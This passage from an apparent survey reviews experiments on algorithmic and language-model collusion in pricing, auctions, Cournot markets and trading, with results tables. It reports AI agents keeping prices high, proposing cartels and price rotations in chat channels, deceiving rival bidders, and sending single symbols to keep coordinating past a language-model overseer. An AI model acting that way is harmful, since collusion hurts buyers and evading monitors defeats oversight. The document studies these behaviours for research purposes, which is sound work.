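These low second-price bids also give users a reason to mislead their own agents. A user who honestly reports a value of 0.4 will always lose to a rival with a value of 0.5. If the user tells the agent that the item is worth 1, the agent wins at an average price of 0.27, which leaves a profit of 0.13. The user cares only about profit, but an outsider who saw bids far above the user's value might take them for spite or error.

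Kolumbus and Nisan find a larger effect in a first-price auction for two advertising slots. When users have equal values and report them honestly, the seller receives 31% of the total value. When they report strategically, one user exaggerates as much as possible, the other understates a little, and the seller's share falls to 11%.

### The algorithm or the auction format?

Rawat also tested contextual bandits and budget pacing. A contextual bandit predicts the profit from each bid using what it can observe, such as a signal about the item's value, and ignores any effect on later rounds. One version, LinUCB, favours bids whose results are still uncertain. Another, Thompson sampling, draws a possible profit for each bid at random from its current probability estimates. A pacing controller scales its bids up or down to keep its spending on track, like the budgeted advertising software described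 earlier, without estimating the profit from each bid.

The table compares average revenue in the two formats. In the rows with related values, a bidder's value can depend partly on its rivals' signals, but equilibrium revenue would still be the same in both formats. The pacing figures are on a different scale because they add up the payments from 1,000 auctions.

| Algorithm | Values | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue | Study |
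|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, two patient agents | Both 1 | 0.24 | 0.95 | Banchio and Skrzypacz |
| Q-learning, many settings | All 1 | 0.819 | 0.813 | Rawat |
| Q-learning | Related | 0.432 | 0.486 | Rawat |
| LinUCB | Related | 0.411 | 0.507 | Rawat |
| Thompson sampling | Related | 0.486 | 0.532 | Rawat |
| Multiplicative weights | 1 and 0.5 | About 0.50 | 0.27 | Kolumbus and Nisan |
| Pacing, multiplicative updates | Vary by bidder and round | 4,441 | 4,073 | Rawat |
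| Pacing, proportional-integral controller | Vary by bidder and round | 4,109 | 3,193 | Rawat |

Which format earns the seller more therefore depends on the bidding algorithm, even though each format creates the same incentives for every algorithm. In a second-price auction, the winner gains nothing by lowering its bid, which keeps both bids high among Q-learners with equal values. The loser gains nothing by raising its bid when its rival bids above the loser's value, which keeps the price low among multiplicative-weights agents with unequal values.

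The higher first-price revenue under pacing probably has a simpler cause. These controllers adjust their bids to their budgets and don't shade them to make a profit, so when budgets are loose, a winner pays more if it is charged its own bid than if it is charged the second-highest bid. The proportional-integral controllers brought in about the same revenue in both formats when budgets were tight.

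Adding bidders had a more consistent effect than changing the auction format. In Rawat's experiments, going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 21% of the average for Q-learning with fixed values and by 57% for LinUCB. Under pacing, the size of the budget mattered most. A tight budget lowers bids much as collusion would, so a seller who saw only the bids could easily confuse the two.

### Learning traders

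Traders in a securities market can also profit by holding back. If a trader knows that a share is worth more than its price, a large order to buy it pushes the price up and reveals what the trader knows. Several informed traders would earn more together if each bought less. Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), simulated such a market with Q-learning traders. The traders learned to trade cautiously without communicating. They earned more than they would have in competition, and prices reflected less of what they knew.

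Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways that trading algorithms can learn to hold back, depending on how much noise there is from other people trading for unrelated reasons. When there is little noise, an unusual price is a sign that somebody has traded too much, and the algorithms learn to punish it by trading aggressively. When there is a lot, prices are too noisy for punishment to work, but the algorithms can still end up trading cautiously because of a bias in how they learn. If a large order happens to lose money, the agent lowers its estimate of what large orders earn and stops placing them, so it never finds out that it was unlucky, whereas if a large order happens to do well, the agent repeats it and soon corrects the estimate. These algorithms can therefore keep their profits high despite noise that would break up a human cartel.

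## Do language models keep prices high when they compete as sellers?

Fish and colleagues had language models compete as sellers for 300 periods, with no training beforehand, and the models' prices ended up well above the one-shot equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning sellers also settled on high prices in the same market, but took a very long time.

### Two sellers and a short instruction

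As before, the one-shot equilibrium price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. The sellers don't know the demand formula. Each sees both firms' past prices but only its own sales and profits, and they cannot exchange messages. The prompt doesn't include the fact that the rival is a program, or any advice about cooperating, retaliating or avoiding price wars.

Fish and colleagues first checked which models could set a sensible price with no competitor. GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) found the monopoly price in all three runs. GPT-3.5, Claude Instant, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 never did, and Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs. The main experiment therefore used only GPT-4.

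It compared two prompts, running each 21 times. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. The first then repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Over the last 50 periods, both prompts produced prices above the one-shot equilibrium. With the second prompt, prices averaged 1.69, about halfway from the equilibrium to the monopoly price. With the first, prices were substantially higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the first prompt whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more, the agents consistently answered yes. So the second prompt's extra sentence about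 undercutting lowered prices by changing what the agents paid attention to, not by giving them new information.

Prices stayed high when demand varied at random, when one firm's product was better than the other's, and when the two firms used different prompts. In the last case, the agent with the first prompt charged more than its rival and earned less. Adding a statement to the second prompt that earlier profit is always better than later profit should have weakened any collusion that relied on patience, but the average price hardly changed (1.685, against 1.689).

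Fish and colleagues first circulated the study in January 2024 and last updated it in August 2026. A one-page abstract has appeared in the proceedings of the 27th ACM Conference on Economics and Computation. The main results still come from GPT-4, but the new version adds 21 runs with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) at a high reasoning setting, using the first prompt. In these runs, prices averaged 1.79, about 70% of the way from the one-shot equilibrium to the monopoly price. Profits rose only 43% of the way, less than with GPT-4 and the same prompt. Fish and colleagues did not rerun the second prompt, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.2 is as sensitive to wording.

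### Do price wars explain it?

The agents may have kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues split the agents' written plans from all 42 runs into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were about avoiding one, and the first prompt, which led to higher prices, produced more of them.

To test whether such notes affect prices, the researchers rewound each run to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and deleted its other notes. Over 3,024 trials, the next price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. Inserting sentences about undercutting instead lowered it by 0.038. Both tests deleted the other notes, so the deletion cannot explain why prices rose in one and fell in the other.

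The agents therefore act on notes about price wars, but the effect is less than a tenth of the gap between the one-shot and monopoly prices, and fewer than 0.3% of the sentences mentioned price wars. Fish and colleagues therefore call this concern only part of the explanation. They also found a larger effect with the second prompt (0.058) than with the first (0.020), and suggest that agents with the first prompt were already avoiding price wars without writing about them. Alternatively, those agents' prices may have already been high, with less room to rise.

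In practice, the agents retaliated only mildly. With the first prompt, when a rival's price was 0.20 lower in one period, the agent's own price was about 0.02 lower in the next, and the effect then faded. With the second prompt, the agent's price was less than 0.005 lower. The Q-learning sellers studied by Calvano and colleagues responded to a cut of 0.20 by lowering their own price by more than 0.20.

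A response of 0.02 would not deter a seller that understood the market from cutting its price. A seller that cut its price from 1.78 to 1.58 for one period would gain 0.032 in profit, according to the demand formula, and then lose about 0.021 in total to the response. The 0.02 estimate comes from ordinary price movements, and the agents might react more strongly to a sudden large cut. If they would not, the language models kept prices up because they expected more retaliation than they would have met, or because they didn't search thoroughly enough for a profitable cut.

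### Patience and information

Besides patience, collusion requires that sellers can see when a rival cheats. Let C be a seller's profit at the high price, D its profit in the period when it undercuts, and N its profit in the price war that follows. If the rival notices the cut with probability ρ, keeping to the high price is worthwhile when the discount factor δ satisfies

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)).

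If ρ is 0, nobody punishes the cut and no δ below 1 is high enough.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested both conditions in the same two-seller market. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and set the discount factor in the prompt to 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for a short-sighted one. Each condition had 10 runs of up to 1,000 periods, and a run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods. They then repeated some conditions with GPT-5-mini, with five runs each. The table gives average prices.

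| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Both patient, one cannot see the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Patient language model and trained Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | – |
| Patient language model and Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | – |
| Both patient, one a smaller model (14 billion parameters) | 1.78 | – |

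The DeepSeek prices in the first four rows fit the theory well. In one run with unequal information, the seller that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60. The other seller tried charging more, got no response, and then settled at 1.55, undercutting its rival. The formula implies that this seller has the stronger temptation to undercut, because its rival is unlikely to notice.

GPT-5-mini's prices moved in the same direction, but their levels make little economic sense. The patient sellers charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. At that price, each earns about 0.24 per period, barely more than the 0.22 it would earn at the one-shot equilibrium and far less than the 0.34 it would earn at the monopoly price. The short-sighted sellers charged 1.05 and earned about a tenth of the one-shot equilibrium profit, although their only goal was profit in the current period. GPT-5-mini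 seems to have treated "patient" as a reason to charge a lot and "short-sighted" as a reason to charge very little, much as older models bid higher when prompted to seek risk.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that pairing a language model with a Q-learner breaks up collusion, because the two never settled on a common price. But when the Q-learner kept learning, the final price was as high as with unequal information, which they count as weakened collusion. Their test for settling measures only whether prices stay close together, so failing it doesn't show that buyers pay less.

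In a study with a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, the information the agent received again mattered more than how it stated its price. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using the model. In the first, modelled on the set-up of Fish and colleagues, the agent named a price every period after reading the full history of both sellers' prices. In the second, the agent saw only a summary of its own sales and profits at each price. Every 25 or 50 periods it assigned a probability to each of 21 possible prices, and software drew its prices using those probabilities until the next update.

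Both versions competed against copies of themselves in a market where the cheapest seller makes every sale. The unit cost was 0.10, and buyers would pay up to 0.36. In theory, the price should be close to cost. When the agents saw full histories, buyers kept only 15% of the total gains from trade, which corresponds to an average price of about 0.32. When the agents saw summaries, buyers kept 95%, at a price of about 0.11.

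To find out what kept prices high, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the market that Fish and colleagues had used, with five runs per version. They scored prices on a scale from 0 (the one-shot equilibrium price) to 1 (the monopoly price). The original version scored about 1, as did versions in which the agent had to choose from a list of prices or assign probabilities to them. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the score, as did replacing the full history with a summary. Doing both lowered it further, and the complete alternative version scored 0.13. Individual runs varied widely, so these figures are rough.

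The agents' notes changed along with their prices. At least 96% of notes discussed the rival when agents had full histories and could see rival prices, compared with at most 6% when they had summaries and rival prices were hidden. An agent that can't see its rival's prices has less reason to worry about a price war, so this result fits the explanation of Fish and colleagues. It also fits a simpler explanation, that agents copy each other's prices when they can see them.

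Prices can stay high even when one of two competing sellers cannot see the other's prices. In one 300-period run, an agent with full information faced one that saw only its own results. The fully informed agent kept returning to a high price, and the other learned to charge slightly less. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods, far above cost, and the less informed agent took 71% of the profit.

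### More sellers and different models

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient DeepSeek sellers, and found prices 36%, 11% and 3% above 1.47, the one-shot price for two sellers. The one-shot price falls when more sellers join, so comparing every market with the two-seller price makes the five-seller market look closer to competitive than it was. The table shows each result alongside the one-shot and monopoly prices for the same number of sellers, calculated from the experiment's demand formula.

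| Sellers | One-shot price | Monopoly price | Average price | Above one-shot price | Share of the gap to monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% | 26% |

Adding sellers beyond the third still helps buyers, but less than the original figures suggest. With five sellers, prices never settled, and the figure of 1.51 is the average of the lowest prices in the final period. The three-seller result may be partly luck, because the monopoly price in that market is 2.00, a round number that the sellers could easily agree on without calculating anything. One seller justified this price in its notes as matching what its competitors charged.

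All the sellers in those markets were copies of one model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studied markets with four sellers and up to four different models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. These were each provider's cheapest models, set to minimum reasoning. The agents received a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' first prompt and saw the last 20 periods. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each. The profit score again runs from 0 at the one-shot equilibrium to 1 at the monopoly profit. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most 5 of the last 50 periods.

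| Sellers | Profit score | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
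| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| 1 of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

A low profit score can result from high prices as well as low ones. The four GPT sellers earned less than they would have at the one-shot equilibrium because their prices drifted far above the monopoly price and they lost their customers.

Mixing models did not reliably lower profits. Across all runs, the average score was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Markets that paired Gemini with either Claude or DeepSeek scored higher than the average of the two models on their own, while the market with one of each scored much lower. After Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, only this last effect was still statistically significant, narrowly and on one of two tests.

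Much of the pattern comes from the models' opening prices and when they stop adjusting them. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stayed at whatever level they had reached. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time and Claude 18%, so high prices in these markets did not depend on swift punishment. DeepSeek benefited from this when paired with Gemini. It charged 1.79 on average to Gemini's 1.85 and earned a profit score of 0.87 to Gemini's 0.59.

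In 4 of the 20 runs with only Gemini, the price never fell from 3.00. In their notes, the sellers called this a stable cooperative equilibrium, but each was earning less than half its one-shot profit. By the demand formula, a seller that dropped to 2.00 alone would have earned about 14 times as much that period. The price stayed high because the sellers failed to test a lower one, not because they colluded successfully.

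A note about avoiding price wars can raise the price a given model sets, but how often different models mention price wars is a poor guide to how much they will charge. DeepSeek mentioned them in 53% of its notes and Claude in only 4%, yet Claude kept prices much higher when each model competed against its own copies. A seller may write about price wars because it is already in one.

### Choosing quantities instead of prices

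Firms that sell a commodity often choose how much to produce and let the market set the price, which economists call Cournot competition. In the one-shot equilibrium, each firm produces more than would be best for the firms together, because it ignores the revenue its rivals lose when it produces more. Firms therefore collude by producing less than they would in this equilibrium.

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had GPT-4 choose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its unit cost. It saw its own past choices and costs, total output, the price and its profit, but not the formulas behind them. Against a rival that always produced the equilibrium amount, GPT-4 reached the equilibrium in all three runs, after 30 periods on average. Against a rival that chose its best reply to GPT-4's previous output, it came within 10% of the equilibrium in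 all three runs.

Two GPT-4 agents competed in nine runs of 300 periods. They invested close to the best amount but cut production, in some cases to half the equilibrium level. Average prices ranged from 10% to more than 80% above equilibrium, and profits were usually higher too, though the two firms did not always gain equally.

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the low output was deliberate, because GPT-4 had handled the simpler rivals well and its investment choices showed that it could optimise. They also calculated that the firms would have reached the equilibrium in about three rounds if both had switched to best replies at any point in the nine runs.

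That calculation shows that GPT-4 could have reached the equilibrium, but not that it had a way to find it. Choosing an investment was also easier than choosing an output, because investing the maximum was always best, while the best output depended on the rival's output, which kept changing. The equilibrium was easier to find against the two simpler rivals, because each either stayed at it or moved towards it. A firm can also produce too little because it has not experimented enough, as when Gemini stayed at 3.00. The higher profits make collusion more plausible here than in Gemini's case, but they could still have come from a lucky mistake.

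In a market with five GPT-4 firms of different sizes, prices averaged 12% to 32% above equilibrium in three runs. The four largest firms, which started with 95% of the market, produced less than their equilibrium amounts. The smallest produced more and earned over twice its equilibrium profit. Like DeepSeek alongside Gemini, it benefited from high prices, which its larger competitors maintained by limiting their output.

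### How far do these results carry?

These markets are much simpler than real ones. Demand is fixed or nearly so, no firms enter or leave, and each firm sells one product. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market omits many real-world complications, and Bichler and colleagues list missing features such as inventories, customers who search for products, and sellers who change prices at different times. Most of the experiments also use the same demand formula with the same numbers, so they do not test independent markets. The winner-takes-all and quantity experiments provide more independent evidence, and both produced high prices under some conditions.

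GPT-4, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 have all kept prices above the one-shot equilibrium in at least one set-up, which weakens the objection that researchers have tried too few models. But the results have also become more varied, so a single figure for how much language models raise prices would mean very little. In Lee's study, prices ranged from near-competitive to well above the monopoly level across cheap models given the same prompt. Gemini 3 Flash went from one extreme to the other when only its set-up changed.

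Fish and colleagues respond to doubts about realism by stressing that their agents needed no instruction to collude. The sellers in the other experiments also reached high prices without such an instruction. This makes the problem harder to detect, because a merchant with no improper intent could contribute to high prices by writing an ordinary prompt. Asking the model would not help either, since ChatGPT answered in October 2024, when Fish and colleagues asked, that it would not lead them to collude with other sellers.

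But this reply shows only that high prices can arise by accident, not how often they would in a market with many sellers, changing costs and managers who review the results. Managers would probably notice some of the failures in these experiments, such as a price of 3.00 that drives away almost every customer, but they would have less reason to question a price of 1.80 that earns a good profit.

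## Do language-model bidders form cartels in auctions and exchanges?

Language models can keep bids low and prices high without exchanging messages. When they do exchange messages, any intention to collude is easier to see, but the effect on prices may not be.

### Low bids without messages

Fish and colleagues added an auction experiment to their study of pricing. Two GPT-4 agents with the same value v bid against each other in 300 consecutive first-price auctions. After each auction, an agent learned whether it had won and what bid would have been enough to win. The researchers used two prompts and ran each 12 times. Both prompts made the user's long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore. Each also included a true statement about bidding, either that "lower bids will lead to lower payments and thus higher profits" for a winner or that "higher bids will make you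 more likely to win the auction".

With the first prompt, the agents often bid well below v, and each earned 0.115v per auction. With the second, they bid about v and each earned 0.006v. The price and the two bidders' profits add up to v, so the average price was about 0.77v with the first prompt and 0.99v with the second.

When both bidders have the same value v, the competitive benchmark is a bid of v, not half of v, because either bidder could profit by outbidding any shared bid clearly below v. Bids are in whole cents, so a shared bid just below v can also be an equilibrium, but a shared bid of 0.77v is too low to be one.

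The Q-learners of Banchio and Skrzypacz also bid low in this auction, but they stopped when they learned what bid would have won. GPT-4 had this information and still bid low with the first prompt, so its low bids probably had a different cause. One possibility is that it tends to bid below its value even when it has no rival to cooperate with over time. The related model GPT-4o did so in the single auctions run by Zhu and colleagues, bidding 0.82 times its value on average. If two bidders with the same value v both bid this way, the winner would pay 0.82v, not far above the price that Fish and colleagues observed.

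### Does anyone punish a cheat?

A cartel differs from a shared habit in how its members respond when one of them cheats. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested this by copying a running market, forcing one agent to cheat for a single period in the copy, and comparing the rival's next move in the two versions, which used the same random seeds. As a check, they also tested agents instructed to punish cheating, and the method usually detected the punishment.

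Tran and Yu's trading market is the type that Dou, Goldstein and Ji used, in which informed traders would trade less as a cartel than as competitors. Tran and Yu score total trading from 0 at the competitive equilibrium to 1 at the cartel level. If traders are in equilibrium, whether they compete or collude, changing the volume of other people's random orders should not change this score, because the traders would scale their own orders to match.

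By Tran and Yu's formula, two traders who follow a fixed rule of always ordering exactly the asset's value score −1.7 at one volume of random orders and 1.2 at twice that volume. The small model Qwen3-0.6B learned this rule when the researchers trained it by trial and error against copies of itself. At the higher volume, it earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would. But it did not react when its rival cheated, and it traded the same way when it had no rival.

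Models without this training also produced misleading scores. Qwen3-8B scored −5.10 in a market with few random orders and 1.37 in one with many, and never responded to cheating. GPT-5.4-nano, with reasoning, scored above 1 in both markets but did not punish cheating, which was profitable. GPT-5.5, also with reasoning, traded almost exactly at the competitive level.

Tran and Yu found one clear exception, GPT-5.2, among nine untrained models that set prices. When given the prompt from Fish and colleagues, it matched a rival's 10% price cut in full, while a seller interested only in current profit would have matched less than half of it. This retaliation was much stronger than Fish and colleagues had measured in GPT-4. However, only two of the eight GPT-5.2 sessions reached cartel-like prices, and the cut had no clear effect on the profit of the seller that made it.

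### Dividing the market

Competitors can also avoid each other by taking separate markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model act as rival firms and choose how much of two goods to produce in each of 50 rounds, without exchanging messages. In the main setting, each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival had the opposite costs. The price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity of that good.

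In the one-shot equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the good that is cheaper for it to produce and 27 of the other. Both goods sell for 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each firm instead makes only its cheaper good and acts as a monopolist, it sells 60 units at 70 and earns 1,800.

GPT-4.1 came close to the second outcome in a run that Lin and colleagues describe as representative. The firms split the goods completely. Consumer surplus, the difference between what the goods were worth to buyers and what they paid, fell to about 73% of its equilibrium level, which corresponds to a price of about 69. Many of the six models tested could divide the markets, but only a few also restricted output enough to hurt consumers.

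A firm could have earned an extra 200 that round by breaking the arrangement and making 20 units of its rival's good. But GPT-4.1's firms never returned to a market they had left. Lin and colleagues attribute this to an understanding that the rival would retaliate, and one firm's notes did mention watching for retaliation.

The prompt is another possible explanation, because it included the advice that producing very little or "even none" of a product could be justified when costs were high. One GPT-4.1 firm similarly explained that it left a market because too much supply was keeping the price below cost. The difference in costs cannot explain the whole result, since GPT-4.1 also divided the goods when the costs were 49 and 50. But the experiment didn't force a firm back into the market it had left, so it doesn't show whether the other firm would have punished the return.

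### A prompt that proposes the cartel

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* that language models tend to cooperate when they play several rounds and know that both sides can gain. One of the games is an auction in which each bidder pays their bid and receives a share of the resource in proportion to it. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Suppose two bidders each value the whole resource at 2. In equilibrium, each bids 0.50, gets half the resource, and earns 0.50. If both bid 0.10, each still gets half but earns 0.90. Each then has a strong incentive to cheat, because it can earn 1.21 by raising its bid to about 0.35 while the other stays at 0.10.

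The agents' bidding depended on their instructions. Agents told to consider only the current round settled on the equilibrium. Agents that had several rounds to consider, but no advice on cooperation, changed their bids slowly, and their final bids depended on their starting bids. The agents that cooperated had a prompt explaining that lower bids would benefit everyone. It set the goal of a "low-bid cooperation state" and advised them to signal with a low bid and punish a rival that took advantage. In one run, these agents had cut their bids to 0.10 and 0.20 by the second round.

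This shows that Gemini can carry out a cartel plan, but not that it would come up with one. With more than two agents, cooperation also failed when each agent saw only the total of the others' actions, even though an agent can calculate its best reply from that total. In a second game, where agents chose quantities, they cooperated for most of the game and began to cheat in the second-to-last round. A profit-seeker also has reason to stop cooperating near a known end, since rivals have little time left to retaliate.

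### Cartels in a chat channel

Agents that can talk need no such plan in the prompt. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on an online forum, describes a simulated exchange in which three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could message one another. The prompt included instructions to maximise total profit and to leave a message empty if the agent had nothing to send, but no suggestion of what to discuss.

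Sellers often used the channel to agree on price floors. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed that the three sellers ask for 65, 66 and 67. Others agreed to take turns. GPT-4o proposed that it ask for 70 and another seller ask for 71, so that GPT-4o would make the sale, and that the two swap places in the next round. Rotation gives the seller who loses one round a reason not to undercut, because it is due to make a sale in a later round.

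OpenAI's model o3 then read the logs and scored them out of 10 for illegality. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. It was 71% for DeepSeek R1, 51% for o3 itself, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36% for Claude Opus 4 and 23% for GPT-4o. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The messages are good evidence that these models will propose a cartel without being asked. The percentages are harder to interpret, because they measure a language model's judgement of what agents wrote, not what buyers paid. A seller that proposes a floor and then undercuts it could still get a high score. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the sellers had pushed prices from 66 to 83, but its account cannot show what the price would have been without the messages.

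Even without a cartel, a seller on the exchange had reason to ask for much more than its cost, provided that no rival undercut it. Each trade took place at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's ask, so a seller with a cost of 50 that faced a bid of 90 would receive 70 if it asked for 50, and 85 if it asked for 80.

The midpoint rule also allowed some odd deals between buyers and sellers. In games where sellers could not message other sellers, DeepSeek R1 told a buyer to bid 50 while it asked for 14, so that they would trade at 32. The high bid and low ask presumably put the pair ahead of their rivals, and the midpoint kept the price moderate. The scorer gave this 10 out of 10 and called it textbook collusion. The deal may have shut out other traders, but buyers and sellers also agree on prices in ordinary trade.

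A stricter definition would separate these cases. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) counts a message as explicit collusion only if it proposes or accepts specific terms for what agents sell to customers and would harm outsiders. This definition excludes buying supplies together.

The prompt may also have made the agents less careful. It described each one as solely an "execution algorithm" and assigned risk checks to another system, so a model could have assumed that the other system would block an illegal trade. But collusive talk has appeared in other set-ups too. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents selling identical goods used their channel to raise prices step by step in one case and to fix them from the start in another, again with no instruction to collude.

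### Do the messages raise prices?

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, made the most direct comparison by running the same market with and without a communication channel for sellers. In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks, and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. Five GPT-4.1 sellers had a cost of $80 per lot, and five buyers had a value of $100. Each could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds, and the researchers ran 10 sessions per condition.

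When sellers could send messages, their asks stayed above $90 on average and became more similar. Without messages, asks were not above $90 after the first 10 rounds. A language model that read the sellers' private reasoning, but not their messages, also found more attempts to coordinate when messaging was allowed.

The effect on actual trades is much less clear. The table gives the average trade price and the sellers' combined profit. The last column estimates the number of lots sold, out of a possible 150, by dividing the profit by the average margin over cost.

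| Condition | Average price | Sellers' profit | Lots sold (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers who could talk got $2.81 more per lot but seem to have sold only about half as many, and they earned less in total. The 95% intervals overlap for both price and profit, so even the direction of these differences is uncertain. A successful cartel would have earned more than competing sellers. These sellers agreed to ask for more, but the buyers, who were also language models, often refused to pay it.

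In the market Agrawal and colleagues study, all five sellers are willing to sell, and all five buyers to buy, at any price between $80 and $100, so supply equals demand across that whole range. They treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between cost and value, but a price of $96 could result from hard bargaining without collusion.

The pressure condition also changed the sellers' objective. In a message, the CEO warned that management was tracking the average price of each seller's trades and would decommission an agent whose margins were too low. A seller could satisfy that demand by making a few expensive sales, and the sellers did roughly that.

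The overseer, another language model, read the sellers' messages. Sellers knew about it and risked losing their licences. If it gave sellers its highest collusion score, it cut their messages to five characters. Some then sent single symbols, such as a downward arrow, apparently to keep coordinating. Prices were lower with the overseer, but added pressure from the CEO brought them back to about $96.

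Language models can bargain in ways that look like collusion even when they cannot message each other. Agrawal and colleagues count repeated one-cent cuts in an ask as a possible signal between sellers. In the double auctions of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, where traders could not send messages, GPT-5.4 traders often moved their offers one cent at a time and never closed the gap between bids and asks. They averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades per round, below the competitive number of 6.

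A seller cartel would also reduce trade, but it would raise the price. Demand and supply in these markets met at $2.00, and GPT-5.4's average price ranged from $1.82 to $2.13 over the five rounds. Buyers and sellers were both holding out for a better deal. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini made nearly all the available trades, and its average price fell from $2.33 to $2.13 over the five rounds, which looks more like slow learning than a cartel.

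### Deceiving rivals

Bidders that communicate can deceive one another as well as cooperate. *Do Language Models Deceive?* (2026) reports that language models bidding for works of art were deceptive in 44% of competitive interactions, without being told to deceive. Their tactics included pretending not to be interested, and their private reasoning differed from what they told others. The 44% figure depends on how the models classified their own tactics.

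A bidder that feigns disinterest is not colluding. If bidders are unsure what a painting is worth, one that seems unimpressed may persuade the others to bid less, and then it can buy the painting cheaply. The seller loses money, as it would to a cartel, but so do the misled rivals.

Competition may not cause the deception either. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where they gathered resources and could talk freely. Agents with fully aligned goals sent deceptive messages more often (28.65%) than agents with competing goals (21.65%). Lying more also doesn't necessarily help a bidder win. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed for a client's work, and explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5's bids more deceptive without improving its success rate.

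## Does wanting to beat rivals break up collusion?

Spite makes agents bid more when buying and charge less when selling, and collusion does the opposite. Both spite and collusion may affect agents that care about relative profit and keep meeting the same rivals. Such agents could be common, since firms often reward managers for outperforming other firms. In *Algorithmic pricing with independent learners and relative experience replay*, Han (2021) cites an estimate that about 43% of S&P 500 firms tie some executive pay to relative performance.

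### Choosing quantities once

Suppose two firms make the same good at unit cost c. They choose their outputs q₁ and q₂ at the same time, and the good sells at a price of a − q₁ − q₂. Both have the same spite weight α and know it, so firm 1 maximises

(a − c − q₁ − q₂)(q₁ − αq₂).

Making one more unit earns firm 1 the margin of price over cost. It also lowers the price by 1, which costs firm 1 q₁ on its own sales and costs its rival q₂. A spiteful firm counts the rival's loss as a gain of αq₂. At the best output these effects cancel:

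a − c − q₁ − q₂ = q₁ − αq₂.

In equilibrium both firms produce the same quantity q, so

q = (a − c)/(3 − α).

The table shows the results for a = 100 and c = 40. The first row, with a negative α, describes firms that value each other's profit as much as their own, as members of a cartel would.

| α | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15 | 70 | 450 |
| 0 | 20 | 60 | 400 |
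| 0.5 | 24 | 52 | 288 |
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 0 |

At α = 1, the price falls to cost. Firm 1 cares only about its profit lead over its rival, which is the margin multiplied by q₁ − q₂. As long as the price is above cost, either firm can improve its lead by producing a little more than the other.

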